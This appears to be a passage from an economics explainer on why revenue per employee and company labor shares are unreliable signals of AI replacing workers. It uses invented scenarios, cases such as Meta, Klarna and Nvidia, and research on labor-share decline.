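**Unfilled vacancies.** In this case the 200 people leave voluntarily at an even pace over two years, and the company does not replace them. It pays no severance, but it pays for the whole AI service from the start. In the first year the AI service costs $6m and the company saves only $5m on pay, so the SG&A ratio rises slightly before it falls. Revenue per employee starts to rise at the first year-end and reaches $263,000 at the second. By the third year every ratio matches the layoff case, but because there was no severance, no charge in the accounts marks when the change began.

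**Fewer hires.** Suppose revenue grows 10% and the company would normally have added 400 people, but AI does the work of 200 of them. Headcount rises to 4,200 and payroll to $420m. The ratios end up almost where they would after layoffs, although nobody lost a job. The ratios change only as fast as revenue grows. As with Microsoft, an outsider can only guess how many people the company would have hired without AI.

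**Staff moved to other work.** If the 200 support workers become salespeople, costs first rise by $6m. The SG&A ratio and the labor share rise, and the other two ratios don't change. If the new salespeople bring in business, revenue per employee rises later. If the 200 move to research and development instead, their pay leaves SG&A and the SG&A ratio drops to 23.6%, the same as after layoffs. That drop is a false alarm, because the company still employs all 4,000 people.

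Companies that pass their savings on in lower prices usually cut costs first, so the ratios initially move as they do after layoffs. When prices then fall, revenue drops by $14m and the change in each ratio partly reverses. Revenue per employee, for example, falls from $263,000 to $259,000. If the lower prices attract customers, the company may need more staff to serve them.

**Savings spent on growth.** A company that spends its savings on growth can replace a good deal of labor without much change in its SG&A ratio. If the company spends the $14m on advertising, the ratio returns to 25.0%, while revenue per employee and the labor cost share stay where the layoffs left them. Block may be doing something like this. Its adjusted sales and marketing expense rose 22% in the first quarter of 2026 while its adjusted product development expense fell, and it told shareholders to expect more such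 spending in the second quarter. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had kept its number of engineers flat for two years and was hiring only in sales, according to the investing site Rallies.

### Why the labor share can fall while employment rises

In the fewer-hires case, the company's labor share drops from 61.5% to 59.2% even though its payroll grows by 5%. Payroll equals the labor share multiplied by value added, and value added grows by 9.1%, which more than offsets the 3.7% relative decline in the labor share.

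The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model of automation that explains when this happens. It treats production as a long list of tasks. Either people or machines do each task, depending on which is cheaper, and technology changes the list in two ways. Machines become able to do tasks that people used to do, and new tasks appear that people do better. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this to separate three effects on the demand for labor:

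- The *displacement effect* is the loss of tasks from people to machines. It lowers both the labor share and the demand for workers.
- The *productivity effect* comes from lower costs. Cheaper production leads to more output, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do.
- The *reinstatement effect* comes from new tasks for people. It raises both the labor share and the demand for workers.

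In a simplified example, 100 tasks each earn an equal share of total income. People do 62 of them, so with an income of 100 they earn 62, a labor share of 62%. If AI takes over 5 of those tasks and total income stays at 100, people earn 57. If lower costs raise total income to 110, people earn 57% of 110, or 62.7, which is slightly more than the original 62 even though their share has dropped. If 3 old machine tasks then disappear and 3 new tasks for people replace them, such as checking the AI's answers, people do 60 tasks and earn 66.

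Whether workers gain depends on the size of the productivity effect, which depends on how much money the machine saves. If the invented company's AI service cost $19m a year instead of $6m, it would still displace 200 people but save only $1m, leaving almost nothing to spend on growth or lower prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so" technologies. A rising AI bill can therefore hurt workers as well as shareholders if the company doesn't rehire the people it displaced.

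*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which runs simulations based on this model, finds that automation can raise or lower wages but always lowers the labor share. The labor share therefore looks like a better indicator than wages. That result covers automation alone, however, and new tasks push the labor share back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo find both forces at work in U.S. industry data. They attribute slower job growth over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement of labor through new tasks and slower productivity growth. Unlike an industry, a single company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its hiring may come at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

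*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. In its model, more AI raises output per worker no matter how easily AI can replace people, but the ease of replacement determines how strong the displacement effect is, and so whether wages keep up with output. If the model is right, revenue per employee should rise both where AI replaces workers and where it mainly helps them.

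## Revenue per employee and what else moves it

Revenue per employee can also rise at a company that doesn't use AI at all. It helps to split the ratio into three parts that multiply together:

revenue per employee = price level × (revenue ÷ value added) × real value added per employee

The price level is what the company charges compared with a base year. Revenue divided by value added is 1.54 for the invented company ($1,000m ÷ $650m), and it rises when the company buys more of what it sells from suppliers. Real value added per employee, or real output per worker, is value added at base-year prices divided by headcount. Labor substitution mainly affects this part.

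Business mix is a fourth source of growth, and it works through the second and third parts. Most large companies run several businesses, and their company-wide ratio is an average across those businesses, weighted by headcount. If a business with high sales per person hires while one with lower sales per person shrinks, the average rises even if neither has changed how it works.

### A 5% rise without automation

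Suppose the invented company sells and repairs equipment, with 2,000 employees in each business. Revenue per employee is $325,000 in equipment sales and $175,000 in repairs. During the year, 80 repair workers retire, and the company hires 80 people to make and sell equipment. It also starts reselling $13m of another firm's accessories at cost, which takes no extra staff. Finally, its prices and its suppliers' prices rise by 2.5%.

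| | Revenue | Value added | Revenue per employee | Change at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | $1,000m | $650m | $250,000 | |
| 80 jobs shift to equipment (mix) | $1,012m | $656m | $253,000 | +1.2% |
| Company resells accessories (purchases) | $1,025m | $656m | $256,250 | +1.3% |
| Prices rise 2.5% | $1,051m | $672m | $262,700 | +2.5% |

Revenue per employee is up 5%, but each equipment worker and repair worker produces as much as before. An outsider could adjust for the price rise using a published price index. Adjusting for the other two effects requires value added and headcount for each business, and US companies seldom publish either.

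Even a real increase in output per worker does not reliably show how many jobs AI has replaced. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, studied a unit of the digital services company Ricoh that used AI to process insurance claims. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* that the unit's productivity tripled while its staff fell from 44 to 39. If the unit had been a separate company with steady prices, its revenue per employee would have tripled while its headcount fell 11%.

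The ratio also grows in normal times, so only faster growth can be a warning signal. Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the New York Fed, found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at US public companies grew 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.7% a year in the 2010s, as Nordqvist reports. With inflation at 3%, an average company's unadjusted ratio would rise by about 5% a year, as much as in the example. Pearce's sample leaves out some sectors, including finance and real estate, and a six-year average can't show whether the growth came before or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far in the economy as a whole predate AI, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*.

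### Inflation

US consumer prices rose 8% in 2022. A company that raised its prices at the same rate, sold the same amount and kept the same staff would have reported 8% more revenue per employee. Analysts usually adjust for this by dividing revenue by a price index, but the choice of index can change the result more than the adjustment itself. Suppose a computer maker's revenue per employee rises 5% in a year when consumer prices rise 3% and computer prices fall 2%. Its real growth is about 2% by the consumer index and 7% by the computer index.

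An industry price index is better for measuring output, and Pearce used industry prices, but such an index removes only the industry's average price change. If a company raises its prices more than its rivals do, the extra revenue still looks like output. This may be a common problem, because the gains in revenue per worker went into profit margins, according to the New York Fed's summary of Pearce's work. Gross margins, the share of sales left after direct production costs, rose from about 34% to 37% between 2019 and 2025. Pearce didn't determine how much of that rise was a return on investment and how much was a windfall.

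Exchange rates can have the same effect as prices. If a US company makes half its sales in euros and the euro gains 10% against the dollar, its revenue per employee rises 5%. Many companies also publish their growth at constant exchange rates, so analysts don't have to remove this effect themselves.

### Recessions and recoveries

Companies usually cut staff more slowly than their sales fall, partly because hiring and training replacements later is expensive. Suppose a recession lowers the invented company's revenue by 10%, to $900m, and it cuts headcount by only 4%, to 3,840. Revenue per employee drops to $234,000. When sales return to $1,000m, the company can serve its customers with the same 3,840 people for a while, and the ratio rises 11% to $260,000. Someone who looked only at the recovery would see a company growing without hiring.

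Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth in US productivity (output per hour worked) is cyclical. When growth reached 4.9% in a quarter of 2025, economists at Morgan Stanley believed that much of the rise was cyclical, Fortune (2026) reports. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, suspects that employers have been getting more out of existing staff, and asks how much of the gain will last once they have used up the slack. By contrast, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the underlying trend in early 2026 at 2.5% a year, the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005. Growth has since been below the 2025 spike but still solid, with output per hour rising 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

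One way to adjust for the business cycle is to compare years at the same stage, such as one peak with the next, but this can take a decade, which is too slow for an early warning. A faster method is to subtract the average change at similar companies. If a company's revenue per employee rises 11% and its rivals' rises 8%, the remaining 3 percentage points are specific to the company. But if the rivals are also replacing workers with AI, the subtraction removes that effect too, so the method fails once AI adoption is common, when a warning would matter most.

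### The hiring surge of 2020 to 2022

Many technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and then cut jobs. Meta is a clear example because its annual reports give a headcount for every year-end. The last two columns show revenue divided by the year-end headcount and by the average of the current and previous year-end headcounts.

| | Revenue | Year-end headcount | Revenue per employee, year-end | Revenue per employee, average |
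|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $70.7bn | 44,942 | $1.57m | $1.76m |
| 2021 | $117.9bn | 71,970 | $1.64m | $1.81m |
| 2022 | $116.6bn | 86,482 | $1.35m | $1.47m |
| 2023 | $134.9bn | 67,317 | $2.00m | $1.75m |
| 2024 | $164.5bn | 74,067 | $2.22m | $2.33m |

Meta's revenue per employee, based on year-end headcount, rose 65% between 2022 and 2024, or 54% after consumer price inflation. Between 2019 and 2024 it rose 15% after inflation, or 2.8% a year, which is not far above Pearce's average for public companies. Most of the growth since 2022 came from Meta reversing its earlier hiring.

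Starting the comparison in 2019 rather than 2022 adjusts for this, but the comparison then spans seven years of price changes, acquisitions and new products, any of which can hide a modest AI effect from the last two years. It also treats 2019 staffing as normal, which may be wrong for a company whose business has since changed.

The starting year matters so much because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, close to the peak in technology payrolls. A before-and-after comparison around that date reflects both the end of the hiring surge and the start of generative AI. But over-hiring becomes a weaker explanation as time passes. Smith (2026), in *U.S. Workers Are More Productive Than Ever. A.I. Isn’t the Key*, reported in July that technology employment had shrunk for 18 months in a row. That decline started around the beginning of 2025, more than two years after the big layoffs began, and a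 company should be able to correct its headcount in less time. Smith still treats AI as a minor cause of the wider productivity gains, behind tight labor markets, digitization and remote work.

### Mergers and sales of businesses

Revenue covers a whole year, but headcount is measured on one day. Suppose the invented company buys a competitor with revenue of $200m and 1,000 employees on 1 October. Its accounts for that year include three months of the competitor's sales, $50m, but all 1,000 of its employees. Revenue per employee falls from $250,000 to $210,000. The next year includes all $200m, and the ratio rises 14% to $240,000. An analyst who sees only the second year could mistake that rise for a sign of AI replacing labor.

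Selling a business can immediately cause a false alarm by raising revenue per employee. If a company with $1bn of revenue and 4,000 employees sells a unit with $60m of revenue and 600 employees on 31 December, dividing the full year's revenue by the remaining 3,400 employees gives $294,000, up 18% from $250,000. The remaining employees bring in $276,000 each, as they did before the sale.

After a large acquisition, US rules require the buyer to publish combined revenue as if it had owned the other company for the whole period, but they don't require a matching headcount. An analyst may find the other company's last headcount in its own 10-K if it was publicly traded, and otherwise has to guess. When a company sells a major line of business, it usually restates its earlier revenue without that line, but not its earlier headcount. The simplest alternative is to leave out any company that has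 recently made a large deal, but this removes many of the biggest employers, as well as companies that bought a competitor to combine the two workforces with the help of AI.

### Year-end or average headcount

Meta's year-end headcount for 2022 still included most of the 11,000 people it had laid off that November, because their notice periods hadn't ended. That overstated the staff Meta meant to keep and so understated its revenue per employee. Based on year-end headcount, revenue per employee rose 49% in 2023. Based on average headcount, it rose 19% and was no higher than in 2019.

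Averaging the headcount delays the signal. Suppose the invented company replaces 200 people with AI on 1 January. Its year-end headcount is 3,800, which correctly gives revenue per employee of $263,000. The average of the two year-end headcounts is 3,900, which gives $256,000, so half of the change appears only a year later. Meta's average-based ratio shows the same delay, rising 33% in 2024 when the year-end version rose 11%. Quarterly headcounts would remove most of the delay, but few companies publish them. An analyst without them can calculate both versions and treat a rise as real only if it appears in both, though this means waiting for the slower one.

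### The seven technology giants and the other 493

In Slok's October 2026 chart for Apollo, revenue per employee at seven large technology companies rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, while at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 it stayed near $550,000. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that the figures are adjusted for inflation and that the seven are Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Slok concludes that AI hasn't paid off outside the technology industry. The chart is weak evidence that the seven have replaced workers with AI or that the 493 haven't.

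The chart starts in 2022, when Meta's ratio was at its lowest in years. By then Amazon had doubled its workforce, from about 800,000 at the end of 2019 to 1.6 million at the end of 2021. Amazon now has roughly two-thirds of the seven companies' employees, so if Slok divides their total revenue by their total staff, the result depends heavily on how many warehouse workers and drivers Amazon has on its own payroll.

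#### Selling AI

Much of the gain comes from selling AI and the computing power it needs. Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most large AI models, brought in $7.2m per employee with about 42,000 staff, up 500% in three years (Duprey, 2026, *Nvidia Generates $7.2 Million per Employee, Up 500% in 3 Years*). Its total revenue of about $300bn, spread over the roughly 2.4 million people who work for the seven companies, adds about $125,000 to their average, compared with about $15,000 three years earlier. On this rough calculation, Nvidia alone could account for around two-fifths of the rise in Slok's chart, with less than 2% of the staff. Nvidia's workforce grew over the same period, and its revenue per employee rose because customers wanted far more chips, at high prices.

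Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out computing power from data centers, which need few people once running. The combined revenue of the seven companies also includes some money twice. If Microsoft pays Nvidia $10bn for chips and rents them out for $15bn over their lifetime, the seven together report $25bn. A single company that made the chips and rented them out would report $15bn.

Slok's earlier work supports this reading. In August, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) found that the AI spending boom was visible only in the profit margins of the companies selling AI. Rogelberg reports Slok's figures, in which margins at the seven rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those of the 493 stayed around 10%.

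The same problem affects official data. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) notes that information-sector productivity has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, far outpacing the overall economy. That sector includes software companies, search engines and data centers. It both uses AI heavily and sells it, so a sector-wide figure can't separate the effects of using AI from those of selling it.

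The seven companies could still be replacing labor with AI, and Microsoft's nearly flat headcount would fit that. But the chart would look much the same if they had only sold AI and used none in their own work.

#### What a flat average can hide

AI could also have replaced workers at some of the 493 companies without visibly moving their flat line. Suppose ten average-sized companies among them each replace a tenth of their staff with AI, which raises their own revenue per employee by 11%. The average for all 493 rises by 0.2%, or about $1,200, which is too little to see on a chart that runs to $800,000.

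Some evidence suggests that companies differ in this way. The Productivity Institute sees early signs of benefit at a small number of large companies outside technology that lead in adopting AI. Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the rise in US productivity growth since 2022 is larger than the pre-pandemic rise but depends on fewer industries. One of these is computer systems design, which includes many companies that build systems for others, so some of its growth may again come from selling AI.

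Opposite movements can cancel out within a single company too. In the same week as Slok's chart, TechSpot reported that the cable company Comcast had lost 144,000 broadband customers in a quarter and planned layoffs so that AI agents could take over customer service. If a company's revenue and headcount both fall by 5%, its revenue per employee doesn't change, no matter how many of the jobs went to AI.

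In June, Apollo's *Still waiting for AI to trickle down* (2026) showed revenue per employee falling at companies with a low market value, and Slok linked their troubles to high interest rates. Duprey (2026), in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, reports that revenue per employee has fallen 14% since 2023, to $122,000, for the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, and risen 20%, to $270,000, for the seven technology giants.

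That last figure is about a third of October's. Apollo doesn't explain the difference, but the June figures may cover only one quarter. Four times $270,000 is $1.08m, close to what the seven companies' annual reports imply. October's lower number could be the same amount in an earlier year's dollars. The two charts also start in different years and show the seven gaining 20% and about 45%. Anyone using such a chart as a warning needs to know its period, price index and weighting, which aren't obvious from the headline number.

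### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for buy now, pay later, avoids some of these problems because it isn't mainly a seller of AI. Klarna (2025) reported in its third-quarter 2025 results that revenue per employee had tripled since 2022 while adjusted operating expenses had risen only 2%, and it credited AI. Payment Expert's *Klarna posts record sales but slips back into loss* (2025) puts revenue growth over the same period at 108%, and Resultsense (2025) gives the headcount and average pay. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

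| | 2022 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $434m | $903m | +108% |
| Employees | 5,527 | 2,907 | −47% |
| Quarterly revenue per employee | $79,000 | $311,000 | about fourfold |
| Average yearly pay | $126,000 | $203,000 | +61% |
| Yearly payroll | $696m | $590m | −15% |

The ratio is four times its 2022 level, not three. Klarna's own figure of $1.1m a year per employee is also lower than the $1.24m calculated from this quarter's revenue and headcount. Klarna probably used average headcount, a full year's revenue or both, which would lower the result for a company whose revenue is growing while its staff shrinks.

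About half of the rise in Klarna's revenue per employee comes from revenue doubling and half from staff halving. Payroll fell much less than headcount because the remaining employees earn more on average. Since total adjusted expenses rose slightly, Klarna must have spent the payroll savings, and a little more, elsewhere.

**Attrition.** Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it hadn't hired "for a few years", and Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* describes a hiring freeze in which AI took the place of new hires. A decline like this can begin without a severance charge, as with the invented company's unfilled vacancies. Some of it may also be a correction of earlier hiring, since Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. Klarna also sold its online checkout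 business in 2024, and any employees who went with it would count toward the drop.

**Contractors.** Klarna's best-documented use of AI is its customer service assistant. By late 2025 the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about $60m, according to CXM (2025), a customer experience magazine. Even if all 853 had been Klarna employees, they would account for only a third of the 2,620 jobs that disappeared. But Klarna bought most of its customer support from outsourcing firms, so most of the agents whose work the assistant took over were never in its headcount. Revenue per employee therefore doesn't capture the clearest labor substitution at the company, and the rise in the ratio must have other causes. Klarna says AI also replaced work in other departments, but it hasn't published a comparable count.

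In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, and planned to use remote workers on flexible schedules, much as Uber uses drivers. Freelancers would again fall outside Klarna's headcount, so revenue per employee would reflect neither the earlier loss of support workers nor their return. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, whose workload continued to grow after this change, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853.

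Some of Klarna's revenue growth needs little labor of any kind. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 27% to $1.042bn while the value of purchases made through Klarna rose 18%, so it earned about 8% more per dollar that shoppers spent (Klarna, 2026). Revenue per active customer rose 24%. Klarna has been making more long, interest-bearing loans and selling some of them to investors, which should let it record the revenue sooner, according to Payment Expert. Recording revenue sooner raises revenue per employee that year, even though staff do the same work.

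US investors who relied on SEC filings also got the numbers late. Klarna listed its shares in the United States in September 2025, and the prospectus it first published that March gave a headcount of 3,422 for the end of 2024, by which point four-fifths of the decline had already happened. An earlier warning was possible from the accounts Klarna had published in Sweden throughout.

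## The labor share of individual companies

Revenue per employee does not reflect what employees earn, and it can rise when a company merely resells another firm's goods. The labor share avoids both problems because it compares pay with value added.

Most US companies, however, won't have to publish total pay until they report on 2027. Economists have therefore studied company labor shares using estimates or confidential government records, almost entirely for years before generative AI. Their results are still useful for reading filings today because they show how far labor shares move for reasons other than AI.

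### Estimating pay from public accounts

The best-known method comes from finance. Donangelo, Gourio and colleagues (2018), in *The Cross-Section of Labor Leverage and Equity Returns*, used Compustat, a commercial database of listed companies' accounts, to calculate:

labor share = staff expense ÷ (staff expense + operating profit before depreciation + increase in stock of finished goods)

The part after the division sign is an estimate of value added. Compustat doesn't separate purchases from other costs, so the researchers couldn't subtract purchases from revenue. Instead, they added staff pay and profit before depreciation, which are what remains after a company has paid its suppliers. The invented company has $400m of pay and $250m of operating profit before depreciation, which gives the same $650m of value added and 61.5% labor share as before. The stock term counts goods made this year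 but not yet sold.

Only about 10% of the yearly company records include staff expense. For the rest, the researchers estimated it by multiplying the company's headcount, averaged over two year-ends, by the average staff expense per employee at companies in the same industry that did report it. They grouped companies into 17 broad industries.

Suppose the companies that report pay in the invented company's industry spend an average of $120,000 per employee, while the invented company spends $100,000. The method then estimates the invented company's payroll at $480m, which is 20% too high. Because payroll appears in both the numerator and the denominator, the estimated labor share is $480m ÷ $730m, or 65.8%, which is only 7% too high. Changes are harder to estimate. If AI replaces 200 junior employees who cost $60,000 each, payroll falls by $12m, but the estimate eventually falls by 200 times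 the industry average, or $24m.

Donangelo and colleagues compared their figures with confidential Census Bureau records of US manufacturers. The correlation with the Census labor shares was 0.56 for companies that report staff expense and 0.55 for the version that fills in missing staff expense with estimates. They concluded that their method approximates the true labor share well, but a correlation of 0.55 means that one measure accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. That may be enough for comparing large groups of companies, but it is weak evidence about any single one. Reported pay matched the Census records only slightly better than estimated pay did, so much of the mismatch must have another source. One likely source is that company accounts cover worldwide operations, while the Census records cover American factories.

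#### Payroll from online profiles

*Evaluating Nature of Expense Classifications* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates the payrolls of 2,847 US companies between 2008 and 2022 from employees' online profiles. It multiplies each company's reported headcount by the average salary that Revelio Labs predicts for its employees. Revelio collects LinkedIn profiles and predicts each person's salary from details such as skills, seniority, location and employer. It bases these predictions on job postings, salaries that workers share online and employers' visa applications.

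They compared these estimates with reported staff expense, with the industry fill-in method and with the median pay that companies disclose in proxy statements.

| Measure | Company-years | Average pay per employee | Correlation with disclosed median pay | Variation in SG&A explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported staff expense | 6,761 | $92,000 | 0.89 | 63% |
| Industry fill-in | 33,703 | $126,000 | 0.32 | 22% |
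| Online profiles | 33,690 | $60,000 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Online profiles plus stock-based pay | 33,690 | $73,000 | 0.76 | 72% |
| Disclosed median pay | 5,523 | $78,000 | | |

The last column excludes rent and advertising from SG&A to focus on labor-related costs. Large companies have both large payrolls and large SG&A, so part of the match only reflects size. But the online profiles still beat the fill-in method after the researchers divided everything by revenue or by headcount.

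The fill-in method does badly here partly because few companies voluntarily disclose their pay, and those that do are often banks, airlines, retailers or companies with unions. Using their pay to estimate pay at other companies carries over anything unusual about this group. Donangelo and colleagues' labor shares still have some value, because an error in pay has a smaller effect on the labor share than on pay itself, as in the example above.

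LinkedIn covers office workers better than manual workers, and Americans better than people elsewhere. The predicted salaries leave out health insurance and pension contributions, and may miss bonuses. An estimated average that is close to but below the disclosed median is probably too low, because average pay is usually higher than median pay.

The profiles have one clear advantage for detecting labor substitution. They include job titles, so an analyst can estimate pay for sales and marketing staff separately, which even the new US accounting standard won't require companies to report. Reported totals will be more accurate than either estimate, but the difference between a company's reported pay for 2027 and its estimated pay for 2022 will partly reflect the change in method.

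### Why profits swing more at high-labor-share companies

Companies' staff costs vary less than their sales. In Donangelo and colleagues' Compustat sample, a 1% fall in sales came with a 0.53% fall in staff expense and a 1.08% fall in other operating costs. Profit therefore absorbs much of the loss when sales fall, and the effect is larger at companies where pay takes up more of value added. The researchers call this *labor leverage*, by analogy with debt, whose payments don't shrink when a company's income does.

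The size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic:

% change in profit = (% change in value added − labor share × % change in pay) ÷ (1 − labor share)

Two hypothetical companies each have value added of $100m. One has a labor share of 40% and the other 80%, so their profits before depreciation are $60m and $20m. If value added falls 5% and pay falls 2% at both in a recession, profit falls 7% at the first company, to $55.8m, and 17% at the second, to $16.6m.

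In the data, faster economic growth raised profits more at companies with high labor shares, as the arithmetic predicts. The labor share rises in a downturn and falls again in the recovery. In the example, it rises from 40% to 41.3% at one company and from 80% to 82.5% at the other, because pay falls by less than value added. Donangelo and colleagues found that one extra percentage point of economic growth went with a labor share about 0.5% lower, on all three of their measures. At the invented company, three extra points of economic growth in a year would lower the labor share by almost one point. Replacing 200 people with AI lowers it by 2.5 points, so a boom alone could produce more than a third of that change.

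### How the total can fall while the typical company's share rises

The labor share of an industry or country is the average of its companies' labor shares, weighted by each company's share of total value added. It can therefore fall even if no company's labor share does.

Suppose an industry consists of an industrial bakery with a labor share of 40% and a chain of craft bakeries with a labor share of 70%. The industrial bakery's value added then grows from $400m to $1,000m, and its payroll grows in proportion. The craft chain doesn't grow, but pays its bakers a little more.

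| | Value added, before | Pay, before | Labor share, before | Value added, after | Pay, after | Labor share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial bakery | $400m | $160m | 40% | $1,000m | $400m | 40% |
| Craft chain | $600m | $420m | 70% | $600m | $432m | 72% |
| Industry | $1,000m | $580m | 58% | $1,600m | $832m | 52% |

The industry's labor share drops by six points, although it fell at neither company and total pay rose by 43%. Economists split such a change into three parts:

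- **Change within companies.** The craft chain's share rises by 2 points, and its weight was 60%, so this adds 1.2 points to the total.
- **Growth of low-share companies.** The industrial bakery's weight rises from 40% to 62.5%. That moves 22.5% of the industry's value added from a company with a 70% share to one with a 40% share, which subtracts 6.75 points.
- **Both at once.** The craft chain's 2-point rise now applies to a company whose weight is 22.5 points smaller, which subtracts another 0.45 points.

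The three parts add up to −6 points. If AI replaced workers throughout the industry, it would lower the total mainly through the first part. The third part matters when the companies that grow are also the ones whose labor share changes, which is common.

### American factories, 1967 to 2012

*The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (Kehrig and Vincent, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses about 1.7 million observations of individual plants from confidential records of the Census of Manufactures, which the Census Bureau takes every five years. The labor share of US manufacturing fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the labor share of the median plant rose by more than 3 percentage points.

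Production moved to plants with low labor shares. In 1967, plants with labor shares between 50% and 80% produced most of the value added. By 2012, plants with labor shares below 32% produced half of it. Workers didn't move with production, so a few plants now produce a great deal with relatively few workers. Almost all of this shift happened within industries. When Kehrig and Vincent leave out the fifth of plants with the lowest labor shares in each industry, the decline in the labor share disappears.

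They then asked how these plants came to have such low shares. For plants that operated throughout the period, they recalculated the total labor share with one factor held at its level in 1982, around when the decline began.

| Plants open from 1967 to 2012 | Change in total labor share, 1982–2012 |
|---|---|
| What happened | −22 points |
| Only labor shares change, weights stay at 1982 levels | −4 points |
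| Only weights change, labor shares stay at 1982 levels | +5 points |

Neither the second row nor the third shows a big fall, so the decline at these long-lived plants did not come mainly from large plants cutting their labor shares or from low-share plants outgrowing the rest. These plants make up only about a twelfth of manufacturing, but a version of the third test that included plants that opened or closed explained just 1 point of a 19-point fall. Most of the decline therefore came from plants whose labor share fell as they grew.

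Over the five years before a plant joined the fifth of plants with the lowest labor shares, its labor share fell by 18 percentage points relative to other plants. Faster growth in value added accounts for 17.7 of those points, lower wages for 0.4 and changes in employment for none. The average plant in this group produces about 2.8 times as much value added per worker as the average plant outside it, but pays similar wages.

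The low shares are also usually temporary. A plant in the lowest fifth has a nearly 60% chance of being out of it five years later, and its labor share typically recovers almost all of the earlier drop. Kehrig and Vincent call these plants "shooting stars" rather than superstars. A steep fall in a plant's labor share usually didn't mean that jobs were disappearing, since employment there had changed no more than elsewhere.

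These results come from factories, which have much less office work than the companies now adopting AI most heavily. The measure of value added subtracts materials, energy and contract work, but not most other purchased services, so a plant that replaced its own cleaners with a cleaning firm would have a lower measured labor share even though people still did the work.

### Listed companies and their losses

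The same divergence appears in companies' public accounts. Hartman-Glaser, Lustig and Xiaolan (2016), in *Capital Share Dynamics When Firms Insure Workers*, studied US non-financial companies in Compustat from 1960 to 2014. Labor costs fell from 22% to 11% of sales for all the companies combined, but rose from 32% to 40% of sales for the average company. The combined labor share of value added fell from 59% to 40%.

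They refined the fill-in method by estimating pay from companies in the same industry and of similar size, which makes 340 groups. This avoids assigning a small company the pay levels of a very large one, but it leaves few companies in each group. Donangelo and colleagues' own sample had about 385 companies a year that reported staff expense, which would be roughly one per group.

The average is also a poor guide to the typical company because a few companies with very high labor shares can raise it a lot. A young biotechnology company with $10m of sales and $50m of pay has a labor cost share of 500%, and ten such companies among 1,000 would raise the average by almost five points. Companies like this seem to have become more common. Hartman-Glaser and colleagues report that the average ratio of operating profit to sales fell from 13% in 1960 to −40% in 2014, mostly because of small companies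 that lost money. A few extreme companies have little effect on a median, so Kehrig and Vincent's median is stronger evidence that the typical labor share rose.

Hartman-Glaser and colleagues attribute the divergence to risk. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a worker usually depends on one, so it makes sense for companies to promise steady pay and let profits rise and fall. Employers and workers agree on that pay before anyone knows how well the company will do. If it becomes a giant, most of the extra income goes to shareholders and its labor share falls. If it does badly, it keeps paying its staff and its labor share rises until it closes. When company fortunes become more uneven, giants lower the total labor share while struggling companies raise the average across companies.

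Swings in individual companies' stock returns and sales more than doubled between 1950 and 2000, which fits this account. The researchers' model reproduces both trends if this risk and companies' excess profits both double. This is only modest support, because the model was built to match those trends. But industries in which risk rose more also had larger falls in average profitability, as the theory predicts.

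They also found that the labor share outside listed companies rose over several decades, so the fall among listed companies was steeper than in the economy as a whole. A total based on SEC filings would therefore have exaggerated the national decline.

### Superstar firms, technology and trade

David Autor and four co-authors proposed the most widely cited explanation for the falling labor share in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). They argue that the largest and most productive companies have low labor shares and have taken a growing share of their markets. In their main test, summarized in Harrison's *Disentangling Various Explanations for the Declining Labor Share* (2024), they compared US industries and found that labor shares fell more where the four or twenty largest companies gained more market share.

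Hartman-Glaser and colleagues base their theory on overhead. Every company needs some staff regardless of its size, such as lawyers and accountants. If a company pays $100m to these staff and 40% of its value added to its other workers, growth in value added from $500m to $1,000m is enough to lower its labor share from 60% to 50%.

Kehrig and Vincent agree with Autor and his co-authors that production moved to companies with low labor shares, but they attribute the low shares mainly to demand, such as for a popular brand or a successful new product, rather than to efficiency. Using records of sales and quantities for individual products, they found that plants with low labor shares charged more than competitors for similar products, and that these plants' prices rose as their value added increased. The plants also spent more on advertising. If the companies had won customers by being more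 efficient, their prices should have fallen. Kehrig and Vincent could only compare prices for products with a meaningful measure of quantity, so it is unclear whether the same holds for software or services.

Harrison tested several explanations together, because studies that look at only one could credit it with the effects of the others. She used company records from France, Germany, Hungary, Sweden and South Korea between 1995 and 2019, about 10 million of which include enough information to calculate a labor share. The United States isn't in the sample, since the database covers few American companies. At industry level, the labor share was lower where each of these was higher:

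| Increase | Associated change in industry labor share |
|---|---|
| Four largest companies' market share, +10 points | −1.6 points |
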